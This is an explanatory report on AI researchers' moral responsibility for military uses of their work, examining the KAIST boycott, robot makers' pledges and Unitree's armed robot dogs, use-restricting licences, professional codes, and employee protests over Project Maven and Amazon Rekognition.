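Only the contractor set out to help the drone find people. The academic wanted a faster detector, the engineer wanted a more capable model, and the safety researcher wanted a less dangerous one. Judging by intention alone would clear those three, along with almost everyone else who supplies an army with anything useful. Lepora and Goodin reject that result, saying in a passage Reagle quotes that it is better to admit to a justified contribution to wrongdoing than to deny doing wrong "on the grounds that your own intentions are pure".

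Researchers and their funders can also have different intentions for the same work. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), by Widder and colleagues, examined calls for grant proposals that the US Department of Defense issued between 2007 and 2023. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, report its conclusion that the label "basic research" gives scientists moral cover while drawing them into a military agenda. Proposals for supposedly basic work were more likely to succeed if they fit the department's objectives, and some calls listed training students "for the defense workforce" among the criteria.

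If the academic's grant came from such a programme, she can no longer say that nobody had a military purpose in mind. But a call for proposals shows only what the funder hoped for. Researchers have long described their plans in whatever terms a funder likes and then done the work they wanted to do, so the calls alone do not show how much the money changed the research.

### Foreseeability

Intention matters less if a researcher could foresee the outcome. Dent (2020), in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*, points out that anyone can decide whether to develop smart weapons, but that it is hard to foresee how research might inadvertently lead to dangerous AI. The academic might say that it was hard to foresee where her own research would lead.

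The best evidence on this concerns surveillance rather than weapons. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023), an early version of a paper that *Nature* published in 2025, linked more than 19,000 papers from the leading computer vision conference to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The papers appeared between 1990 and 2020. The study counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a list of indicators. Among papers cited in any patent, the share cited in surveillance patents rose from 50 per cent in the 1990s to 79 per cent in the 2010s, and the number cited in surveillance patents grew more than fivefold.

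The result held widely, not only at a few specialised laboratories. Kalluri and colleagues found that at 74 per cent of institutions with at least ten papers cited in patents, most of those papers were cited in surveillance patents. The same was true of 83 per cent of countries.

The team also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. According to Nature Asia's (2025) press release on the published version, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people. The authors often called those people "objects", so an academic who publishes an "object detector" may well be publishing a system that detects people. One paper on classifying objects never mentioned humans in its text, but tiny print in a figure listed "person" and "person sitting" among the classes.

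Companies patent many things that they never build, so these numbers don't show how often research ends up in products. Inventors also cite earlier work for reasons other than relying on it, and a keyword search can catch a patent that mentions security cameras only in passing. The percentages leave out papers that no patent cites. Kalluri and colleagues argue that their results can't be put down to unforeseen misuse by "bad actors", because they studied uses that authors had stated themselves. That is fair for what the papers say, but a patent shows what its inventors had in mind, and they were often not the people who wrote the paper.

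A computer vision researcher can now reasonably foresee that her field's work will be used for surveillance. She has much less reason to expect that her own paper will be used in a weapon, although a drone that attacks people must first detect them.

The contractor knew from the start who the customer was, but the engineer and the safety researcher learn that the army is a customer only when they hear of the company's contract. Until then, they can foresee a military use only in general terms. Even afterwards, secrecy may keep them from knowing what the army does with the model. Learning of the contract doesn't make their earlier work more blameworthy, but they do any further work knowing who the customer is.

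### How specific the work is to a weapon

Unlike the academic's original detector, which can be used to count sheep, the contractor's version has few peaceful uses. Many AI researchers seem to make a similar distinction. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at the top machine learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military applications, particularly logistics algorithms.

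People in industry were fairly relaxed about military work in general. In 2019, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed AI professionals at US companies about working on Defense Department projects. Of those who responded, 39 per cent were neutral, 38 per cent positive and 24 per cent negative, and only 7 per cent felt extremely negative. These percentages may not be representative, because CSET sent the survey to several thousand people and got 160 responses. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), the report on the survey, takes its title from two respondents' answers on the best reasons for and against doing such work.

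RAND, a US research organisation, surveyed a larger sample of 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, according to Executive Gov (2022). The engineers came from defence contractors, Silicon Valley and the alumni of university computer science departments. At least a third of the respondents at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI.

These results conflict less than they may seem to, because CSET asked about Defense Department projects, which could include payroll software, while Zhang's team asked specifically about autonomous weapons. But all three surveys predate today's chatbots, so respondents were probably not thinking of the engineer's case. There seems to be no newer survey of researchers on these questions. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries about various military uses of AI in January 2026,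 but the respondents were members of the public.

The engineer's case is hard because a general-purpose model is not specific to weapons, but a system built around it may be. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose two criteria for deciding which military systems need extra oversight. First, machine learning must be necessary for the system to work and must introduce risks of its own, such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar terrain. Second, the system must contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice, and whether or not a human supervises it. A chatbot that ranks targets for an officer would meet both criteria. The 2018 pledge would probably not cover it, because the officer still decides.

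The criteria apply to systems, so they cannot be used to determine what an individual has done. For individuals, it seems more useful to ask whether anyone changed the work to suit the weapon. If the company tells the engineer to improve the model's mission planning for armed drones, his work becomes much more like the contractor's, even if his job title and employer stay the same.

Safety work can also be general or specific to a weapon. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann of LMU Munich won an award at a leading machine learning conference in 2026 for a paper on the misuse of safety methods. LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026) explains their concern that techniques for blocking harmful answers can also suppress legitimate questions about history or politics. Similarly, a method that makes a model follow its operator's instructions more reliably works just as well when the operator is an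 army. A safety researcher who publishes such a method for everyone resembles the academic. If she loosens the model's refusals so that it will discuss targets with this one customer, her work is more specific to the weapon than the engineer's.

### Whether someone else would have done it

Each of the four could say that the drone would have flown without them. Lepora and Goodin treat how essential a contribution was as a question of degree. A contribution is essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if only some of the ways the wrong could have happened required it. In Reagle's example, a back-up assassin whose partner succeeds has made a potentially essential contribution, because the partner might have missed. If others could have done the work, a person has a smaller part in the harm, but still has one.

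The excuse that someone else would have done the work is also too broad. It would clear the contractor as well as the academic, because the arms firm could easily have hired another contractor. And it doesn't release a researcher from a pledge she signed, since she made a promise about her own conduct, whatever anyone else might do.

Joseph Redmon, a graduate student at the University of Washington, co-created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a popular object detector. Clark (2018), in *Import AI 88*, quotes the paper on its third version, which includes sarcastic remarks about who would use it. The paper noted that many of the people doing this research were at Google and Facebook, and that the other heavy funder was the military. It also said that researchers have a responsibility to consider the harm their work might do and to reduce it, adding "We owe the world that much" (The Decoder, *Well-known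 AI researcher quits*).

In February 2020 NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, told authors to add a section on the broader impact of their work. Redmon announced in a Twitter discussion of the rule that he had stopped doing computer vision research, according to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020). *Code No Evil* quotes his explanation that he had loved the work, but its military applications and the privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore".

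Other developers released a fourth version of YOLO that April, so Redmon's withdrawal had as little practical effect as Wiener's refusal in 1947. Redmon had made a decision about his own work, without claiming that he could stop the development of object detection. He did not sign a pledge or ask anyone to join him.

Of the four, the safety researcher may be the hardest to replace. The army might never have bought a model that ignored its instructions one time in ten, and perhaps only a few people knew how to fix that. If so, her contribution was closer to essential than the engineer's, which is uncomfortable for someone who took the job to prevent harm. She can answer, as Schindler could have, that her involvement also did good, for example because the model now refuses some requests it would otherwise have carried out. Whether that is true depends on what the army asks for and whether the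 refusals still work in the version it bought.

### How much control the contributor keeps

Redmon could not take back the code that people had already downloaded, even if he stopped working. The academic likewise gave up control of her work when she published it. She could influence later uses only through decisions she made before then, such as what to release and under what conditions.

The AI company might be able to cut off the army's access, depending on the contract and whose computers run the model. The engineer cannot do this alone, but he can object, ask for a transfer or resign. The safety researcher may have slightly more power, because managers might ask her opinion before a sale and she helps decide what the model refuses. The contractor can withhold future improvements, but his firm keeps what he has already built.

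Engineers often take responsibility only for what they directly control. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises interviews in which Widder and Nafus found this among people who work on one component of an AI system. Developers interviewed for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) similarly left the main responsibility to users, even when they were committed to preventing harm.

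This division of labour leaves gaps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that some risks come from the way components interact and appear only when someone uses the finished system. Each supplier may have been careful, and the user may not know about the danger. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the largest share left to the user. The proposal is for regulated companies, but the principle also works for individuals. Most of the academic's responsibility would then fall before publication, when she still had a choice.

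A person's control also depends on how much they risk by refusing or protesting. Reagle classes an engineer who helps build an oppressive system under threat of dismissal as a complicit collaborator. The threat makes his help less voluntary and so reduces the blame, but doesn't remove it the way a gun to the head would. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia likewise expect more from tenured professors than from early-career researchers, and note that protest can be riskier for international students than for local ones.

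### The case that distant uses are someone else's responsibility

Nathan Wood (2024) argues in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that, despite the hype about autonomy, one or more people will almost always be obviously responsible for deploying a weapon and for everything that follows. Many researchers would go further and say that they themselves are therefore not responsible because, in their view, the decision to launch a drone belongs to an officer who knows the full situation, not to an academic who has never heard of the war.

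Wood's point is a good reply to the pledge signers' worry about culpability, but it does much less to clear the researchers. Complicity in Lepora and Goodin's sense is secondary by definition, which means someone else bears the main responsibility. Identifying that person does not clear those who helped, just as catching a gunman does not make his getaway driver innocent.

The better argument for the academic is that if she is answerable for the drone, then so, it seems, are the people who designed its chips, the mathematicians whose methods she used and the taxpayers who funded her. A charge that applies to nearly everyone gives little guidance. Lepora and Goodin can reply that blame comes in degrees and that most of these people would have very little of it. This seems right, but it means that nearly all the guidance comes from knowledge, specificity and the other factors, rather than from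 the low threshold itself.

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia describe AI researchers as "implicated subjects", Michael Rothberg's term for people who contribute to or benefit from a system of domination without originating or controlling it. They apply the term because military agencies have funded and shaped the field since the 1960s, and because researchers get grants, high salaries and status from it. They advise colleagues to avoid military money where they can and to build coalitions for change. This approach avoids the question of blame, which may help persuade people who would become defensive if accused of killing. It is less useful for interpreting a pledge, because it treats both the contractor and a first-year student as implicated, although only the contractor has broken a promise.

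Others think researchers should move closer to weapons work. The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* takes the usual objections to autonomous weapons seriously but treats them as problems that AI and robotics researchers are well placed to solve. On this view, a researcher who withdraws leaves the design to people who know or care less. The argument is strongest for someone with real influence over the design, which the academic does not have. A signer of the 2018 pledge would also have to break that pledge to follow this advice.

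The laws of war also have a contribution test. Under Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that nobody has settled how this applies to AI models, data and computing centres, and that even individual researchers might become targets if others repurpose their work. But the protocol's test for people is much stricter. Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and publishing an object detector would almost certainly not count.

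Simmons-Edler and colleagues, one of whom teaches at the US Army War College, do not ask researchers to refuse military work. They want more AI experts involved in writing the rules. They worry partly about how weapons will affect AI research, a concern several of them raised in a 2024 paper. They expect governments to restrict what researchers may publish and where they may travel, because civilian and military AI are so similar. They also fear that universities will draw students into defence work without telling them clearly or letting them opt out.

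They recommend that universities and companies publish their own rules for keeping civilian research independent, disclose military funding, and separate civilian from military staff, models and infrastructure. Students and junior researchers would do classified work only if they chose to, and review boards like those for experiments on human subjects could assess a project's military implications. Under such rules, someone in the engineer's position would learn about the army's project before working on it, and could decide whether to take part while it was still relatively easy to refuse.

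## Boycotts, licences and professional discipline since 2018

University rules of that kind help people refuse work at their own institution. In 2018 a group of AI researchers tried to set a limit on a university where none of them worked, by threatening to cut off contact with it.

### The KAIST boycott

On 20 February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading state-run university, opened the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence with the South Korean arms company Hanwha Systems. Jun (2018), in *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, reported that 25 KAIST researchers would take part. The centre's four priorities were a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and object tracking. A Hanwha official hoped to finish all four by the end of the year.

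Jun wrote in The Korea Times that the partners were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms", and later in the article that AI arms in general "would search for and eliminate targets without human control". The newspaper had not reported that KAIST was developing weapons of exactly this kind, but the boycott's organisers later combined the two phrases in a press release as if it had. Object tracking and a self-steering submarine could, however, both be parts of such a weapon.

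Toby Walsh, who had helped launch the 2015 open letter, began asking KAIST about the centre in early March. On 4 April, still without the assurances he wanted, he published the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). The signers declared they would "boycott all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or contribute to any research project involving it. The published list has 57 signers from 30 countries, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but none from South Korea.

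The boycott letter is a pledge because its signers made a promise about their own conduct. It is better drafted than the pledge many of them signed that July, since it lists the acts it rules out and states what would release the signers.

KAIST responded within hours, according to the Taipei Times (2018). Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons. He also said it would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". Only the second statement is a promise, and Shin took its key phrase, "meaningful human control", from the boycott letter, which did not define it.

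Shin did not close the centre. The next day KAIST said it would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defence research (Park, 2018, *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*). The university had also removed the news of the centre's opening from its website and begun calling Hanwha Systems an "IT firm". In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), Shin described the centre's work as logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training. He left out object tracking, the task closest to choosing targets, although KAIST included it in the list the Taipei Times printed.

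Walsh welcomed "two significant concessions" but told reporters it was unclear how anyone could keep meaningful control of a submarine that cannot communicate under water. He consulted the other signers, and they called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after announcing it. In their press release, reproduced in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018), they praised a "swift and clear commitment" and did not mention the submarine.

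### Why it ended so quickly

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) attributes much of AI researchers' influence to their bargaining power, which depends on how much each side can make the other lose and how much it can bear to lose itself. In April 2018 the signers had a clear advantage. They would have lost contact with one university, while KAIST, which had about 60 professors working on AI, would have lost visits from and joint projects with several of the field's most famous researchers. The signers had also chosen a good time, since a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons was due to open in Geneva on 9 April and journalists were already interested in the subject.

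KAIST could also comply with little change. It said it had never intended to build such weapons, and it kept the centre, its partner Hanwha and all four tasks. Shin would hardly have agreed within hours if the signers had demanded that KAIST close the centre. He would have had to break with Hanwha and perhaps offend the army, with which KAIST had signed an agreement on combat development the month before.

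It also helped that the letter was addressed to one person who could give the assurance alone. The 2018 pledge was not addressed to anyone in that position, and no single person could have done what the signers of the 2015 letter wanted.

A boycott of "any part of KAIST" would also have punished people who had nothing to do with the centre. Only 25 researchers were due to work there, but a KAIST medical researcher hoping for a joint project with one of the signers would also have lost the chance. Critics of the physicists' missile defence pledge made a similar complaint about pressure on colleagues. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* cites the KAIST letter as an example of action by researchers. Like the KAIST signers, it does not call on universities to give up military funding altogether.

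### What KAIST did afterwards

No public record seems to show that anyone checked whether KAIST kept its promise. The signers had not asked for inspections, reports or a review date. Jun (2018), in *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*, reports that KAIST set up an ethics subcommittee on AI and invited Walsh to speak about autonomous weapons at a workshop that June. These gestures were friendly, but they did not let outsiders see the centre's work.

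KAIST's ties with Hanwha continued. Lee reported in *Hanwha Systems Signs MOU with KAIST for AI Research Collaboration* that Hanwha Systems agreed in 2020 to support research at KAIST's graduate school of AI for three years and to favour its students for internships and jobs. In 2023 Hanwha Aerospace, Hanwha Systems' parent company, opened a centre at KAIST to develop autonomous driving for military unmanned vehicles, with tasks running until the first half of 2026. In October 2026 the defence ministry opened the first of five planned defence AI centres. Jhoo (2026) reported in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* that KAIST will support another, in Daejeon, which is to work on agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

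None of this proves a breach, because Shin promised only to avoid autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and a vehicle can navigate a field on its own without choosing whom to shoot. But one aim of the 2023 centre, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*, was to let a vehicle work out its position while an enemy jams radio signals. If the vehicle is armed and the jamming also cuts its link to the operator, Walsh's question about the submarine applies to it too. Shin made the promise in the university's name, so it should still hold under later presidents. It is not publicly known whether KAIST considers the promise when choosing projects.

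### The robot makers' promise and Unitree's armed dogs

Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robot makers made their promise in October 2022 without any threat of a boycott. They were worried about customers arming their robots, after videos appeared of commercial robots with weapons attached. The Robot Report quotes Robert Playter, the chief executive of Boston Dynamics, on "makeshift efforts by individuals" to do this. Playter thought the public would accept commercial robots only if it could trust them.

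ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the letter as one signer published it, contains commitments of very different strength:

- The companies will not weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them, and will not support others in doing so.
- "When possible", they will review what customers intend to do with the robots.
- They will explore technical features that could reduce the risk. This commits them to looking but not to installing anything.

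They also called on policymakers to prohibit misuse. Their promise about other people's weapons uses "support", the same vague word as in the 2018 pledge. They used the stronger verbs "authorize" and "enable" only in their request to the rest of the industry.

The companies added that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. This means that they do not object to the weapons governments already have, but it does not permit armies to arm the robots. The promise makes no exception for military customers, so a company would break it by selling a robot dog to an army that has said it will mount a rifle on it.

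In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog firing a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia. The dog had Unitree's name on its side, according to AOL's *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*, a syndicated Guardian report. Majumdar, in *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat*, counted two dogs at the exercise, weighing around 15 and 50 kilograms. Kharon, a commercial research firm, describes a Chinese military video from April 2025 in which a Unitree Go2 carries an automatic rifle. That July, a training exercise at a Chongqing vocational college included two Unitree dogs, one with a rifle and one that launched a rocket across an athletics field. Udinmwen (2026), in *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads*, reported that an armed version of a newer, wheeled model had appeared in joint drills in Mongolia.

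Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military. Its marketing manager, Duke Huang, said in *China's robotic dogs still a novelty to most* that the company had learned of the 2024 video "from the internet, just like everyone else". He said Unitree could not control what buyers did with the dogs but was thinking about how to prohibit military use in future. In August 2025 the company stated that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, considers this more or less true, because the Chinese state can bring civilian technology to the army without a contract or the company's consent.

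If so, Unitree has kept the first part of its promise, since nobody has shown that it armed a robot itself. It is harder to tell whether it reviewed its customers' intended uses, as it also promised. Kharon found that at least eight of the universities that bought Unitree products hold licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, stated in December 2022, two months after the letter, that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". The phrase may only be the name of an academic subject, since the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites a procurement notice from the same month about building up a discipline called "Ordnance Science and Technology". Even so, given its promise, Unitree should have asked why a weapons department wanted a robot dog.

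Unitree may not be free to discuss the Chinese army's use of its robots in public. In March 2025 China introduced rules restricting what people may publish about its military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, told Kharon that Unitree could not legally disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots. Kharon received no reply to its questions.

The co-signers do not seem to have taken any public action. The letter gives them no way to investigate or expel a member, and ANYbotics' copy lists Unitree alongside the other five. They also compete with Unitree, whose robot dogs cost under $3,000, compared with $75,000 for Boston Dynamics' Spot, according to Kharon. An accusation from them would therefore have looked self-interested.

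Unitree was later penalised for reasons unrelated to its pledge. In May 2025 members of the House committee asked three US agencies to investigate the company for supporting China's military. They said that it had signed a partnership with Jianshe, one of the developers of the Chinese army's "Machine Wolf", though they relied partly on posts on Chinese websites. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, which are barred from direct contracts with the department, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. The lawmakers objected specifically to Unitree helping China's military; US Marines had themselves tested a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher in 2023, Kharon reports. The US military had also unintentionally paid for some of Unitree's technology. Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot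 dogs*, traces the designs of the company's most successful robot dogs to innovations that the military had funded.

### Licences that forbid certain uses

Huang remarked that Unitree cannot control its buyers, and some programmers have tried to solve the same problem with copyright. Copying software requires its owner's permission, and the owner can attach conditions to that permission. A user who breaks those conditions may be infringing copyright. A US appeals court accepted this in 2008 in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a dispute over free software for model railways.

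The Hippocratic License, which the software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke released in 2019, relies on this mechanism to forbid uses that violate human rights. Since 2021 authors have been able to add optional clauses, including one that excludes military activities. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) similarly list forbidden uses of AI models, and require anyone who passes on a model or a modified version to pass on the restrictions too. The language model BLOOM, from the international research collaboration BigScience, and the image generator Stable Diffusion both came out under such licences in 2022.

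The academic in the earlier example, whose object detector ended up in a drone, could have published it under a licence of this kind. But the restrictions for BLOOM and Stable Diffusion cover matters such as disinformation and medical advice, and do not mention weapons. A Hippocratic License with the military clause would have excluded the army. It would also have put off some civilian users, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that exclude fields of use.

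No author is publicly known to have won a court case against a military user under either kind of licence. An author would first have to discover that her code was in a secret weapon, and then sue the arms firm or the army. If the army were American, she could claim damages but could not get a court order to stop the use, because US law does not allow such orders against the federal government in copyright cases.

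Even a company as large as Meta has not had much more success. Its licence for the Llama models, which anyone can download, prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions linked to the army, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it could not take back a model the researchers had already downloaded. A few days later Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama. A model's owner can drop a licence restriction when it chooses, and the engineers who built the model usually have no say in the decision.

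### Complaints to a computing society

Unlike a licence, which binds the people who use a piece of work, a professional code binds a society's members wherever they work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society with roughly 100,000 members, revised its code of ethics in 2018. The code tells members to avoid harm and treats breaches as inconsistent with membership. It says members who notice a breach should consider reporting it to ACM, which can investigate and impose penalties up to expulsion. The IEEE, a large engineering society, can also censure, suspend or expel members for breaking its own code.

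ACM's code does not forbid work on weapons. When harm is an intended part of a system, those responsible must "ensure that the harm is ethically justified" and keep it to a minimum. An engineer accused of misconduct for working on an autonomous weapon could therefore cite Ronald Arkin's argument that such weapons might spare civilians, and a disciplinary panel would have to decide a question that divides the field. ACM has published a hypothetical case on the subject as a teaching aid for applying the code, not as a disciplinary ruling. In it, a defence contractor called Q Industries equips its crowd-monitoring robots with tear gas and then receives secret requests from governments for lethal versions.

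There seems to be no public record of the ACM or the IEEE disciplining a member for work on weapons or for building a harmful AI system. Complaints can be confidential, so there may be unpublished cases, but a secret reprimand would do little to warn other members. An expelled member could return to the same project, since AI engineers generally need no state licence and many never join a professional society. Employers have more power over them, and some have dismissed staff who protested against military contracts.

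## Employee petitions against military and surveillance contracts, 2016 to 2025

Google and Microsoft dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 and 2025 after protests against the companies' contracts with Israel. By then technology workers had been trying for eight years to stop their employers from selling to armies, police forces and immigration agencies. Most of the texts they signed were petitions that committed them to little or nothing. The earliest large text was a pledge whose signers said they would resign if necessary.

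### The "Never Again" pledge

In late November 2016, shortly after Donald Trump first won the presidency, a group of technology workers met at the San Francisco offices of Stripe, a payments company. During his campaign, Trump had spoken of a database to monitor Muslims, which technology workers would have to build. After the meeting, Leigh Honeywell, then a security manager at Slack, drafted a pledge with several co-organisers, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation she later joined. They published the pledge in mid-December with about 60 signatures and had nearly 3,000 when they closed it.

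South Asia Citizens Wire's *US software designers and tech workers take a pledge* (2016) gives the full text. The signers refused to take part in creating databases that would let the US government target people by race, religion or national origin. They also promised to argue inside their companies for collecting less data and encrypting more of it. If they discovered a misuse of data that they considered illegal or unethical, they would follow a series of steps:

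1. They would try to correct it with colleagues and managers.
2. If that failed, they would speak out in public and blow the whistle, without endangering users.
3. Those with enough authority would use every legal defence to stop it.
4. Those without authority would "resign from our positions rather than comply" if their employer forced them to take part.

The fourth step of the "Never Again" pledge requires an engineer to resign, but only if her employer makes her do the objectionable work herself. If a colleague builds the database, she may stay, although she should already have complained and gone public. The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons has no similar step. The "Never Again" signers also refused to "facilitate mass deportations", but this refusal appears in the introduction, not among the numbered duties. If a signer's firm merely hosts an immigration agency's files, her numbered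 duties depend on whether she considers the hosting unethical.

The day after the launch, executives from ten large companies, including Google, Amazon, Apple and Facebook, met Trump at Trump Tower. Within days Apple, Google and Uber said they would not help to build a Muslim registry. The ACLU credits the activism for these statements, and the timing makes that plausible. But the administration never asked the companies for such a registry, so the signers' main promise was not tested. Their words about deportation were more relevant, because several technology companies sold services to the immigration authorities during Trump's first term. There seems to be no record of how many signers resigned over these sales.

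One signer, Coraline Ada Ehmke, went on to write the Hippocratic License.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to have software analyse drone video, because its drones were recording far more than its analysts could watch. Google signed a contract that September to supply image-recognition tools. Google worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, which The Intercept (2018) describes as an attempt to conceal the deal. Many Google employees learned of the contract only when word spread inside the company in late February 2018, and reporters published the story in March.

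Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. *We work for Google* (2018), a staff letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published by The Guardian, replied that this ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to assist with those tasks. The letter demanded that Google cancel the project immediately, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". It gave both moral and commercial reasons, warning that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

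The letter had more than 3,100 signatures when The New York Times reported on it in early April, and nearly 4,000 by mid-May. The signers did not promise to do or refuse anything themselves, but about a dozen employees resigned, according to Gizmodo (2018), which spoke to several of them. Some thought humans, not algorithms, should do potentially lethal work, and others had lost trust in how executives handled criticism. One said that leaving was "the strongest possible statement I could take against this". That year, nine engineers in the cloud division also refused to build a security feature that Google needed for classified work, and the company postponed it. The employees who resigned or refused this work took a greater risk than the petitioners, although they had not pledged to do so.

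According to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, more than 90 academics wrote their own open letter supporting the employees and calling for a treaty against autonomous weapons.

On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Executives had played Maven down as a $9 million project, but internally they expected it to grow to $250 million a year and lead to other defence contracts. The petitioners had asked Google to stop at once, but its algorithms went on supporting operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended.

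### The list of things Google would not do

Six days after Greene's announcement, Pichai published Google's AI principles. Most were general aims, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. The last part listed four kinds of application that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
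- surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms"
- technologies intended for uses that would breach generally recognised international law or human rights

The list was a company pledge, but it was narrower than the policy the employees had asked for, because much "warfare technology" is not a weapon. Pichai wrote that Google would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

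Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, asked which weapons do not have causing injury as their principal purpose, and whose norms the surveillance clause referred to. A manager could probably have approved the Maven contract again under the principles that the protest had produced. The software labelled objects in video so that analysts could find them, and Google could have argued that its principal purpose was analysis, with injury an indirect result. Watching people from drones in a war zone also does not clearly violate an accepted norm.

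That autumn, Google withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion, and said that it "couldn't be assured" the work would align with its principles, according to CNN (2025). Google also admitted that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might have lost the bid anyway.

Only Google could change the list or decide whether the company had broken it. In the document, Google mentioned a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

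### Who did the work after Google

In March 2019 Kent Walker, a senior vice president at Google, told staff in an email that an unnamed technology company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. He added that Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new vendor. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, saw the arrangement as a hedge on Google's promise to leave the project. Renting out basic computing is much less specific to a weapon than training a model to find vehicles in drone video, but it still contributed to a project that the petitioners had wanted Google to leave altogether.

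The new company also maintained the algorithms Google had built. Maven's staff kept using them despite the petition until early 2020, when Apple bought the company and stopped the work, according to Kraus (2026) in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project.

Microsoft and Amazon had also worked on Maven, and Palantir, a data analysis company, became its main industrial partner. Poulson, in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*, doubts that anyone simply "took over" from Google, because public records do not show what Amazon and Microsoft went on doing and the project always covered much more than drone video. Maven has since grown much larger. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract at over $1 billion in May 2025,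 when the main software reportedly had more than 20,000 users. An operator can now use one program to select a target that the AI has detected, compare the aircraft or missiles available and order the strike. The United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran.

The 2018 letter was therefore right about where the technology was going, and Greene's assurance was true only of the early version. A human still approves each strike, so the system falls outside this report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. However, Kraus cites an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

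### Face recognition at Amazon and headsets at Microsoft

Google's retreat encouraged employees at other companies. In June 2018 Amazon employees wrote to their chief executive, Jeff Bezos, about Rekognition, a facial recognition service Amazon had been marketing to police forces. They demanded that Amazon stop selling it to law enforcement and stop hosting Palantir, whose software immigration authorities used. They also wrote that they refused to build tools that violated human rights. This was a promise, but they did not say what signers would do if a manager insisted. By October about 450 employees had signed.

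Amazon kept selling Rekognition to the police for two more years. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd and two days after IBM left the face recognition business, it announced a one-year pause, saying it wanted to give Congress time to write rules. It extended the pause indefinitely in 2021. The staff letter may have helped make the subject controversial, but it was not enough on its own to make Amazon stop the sales.

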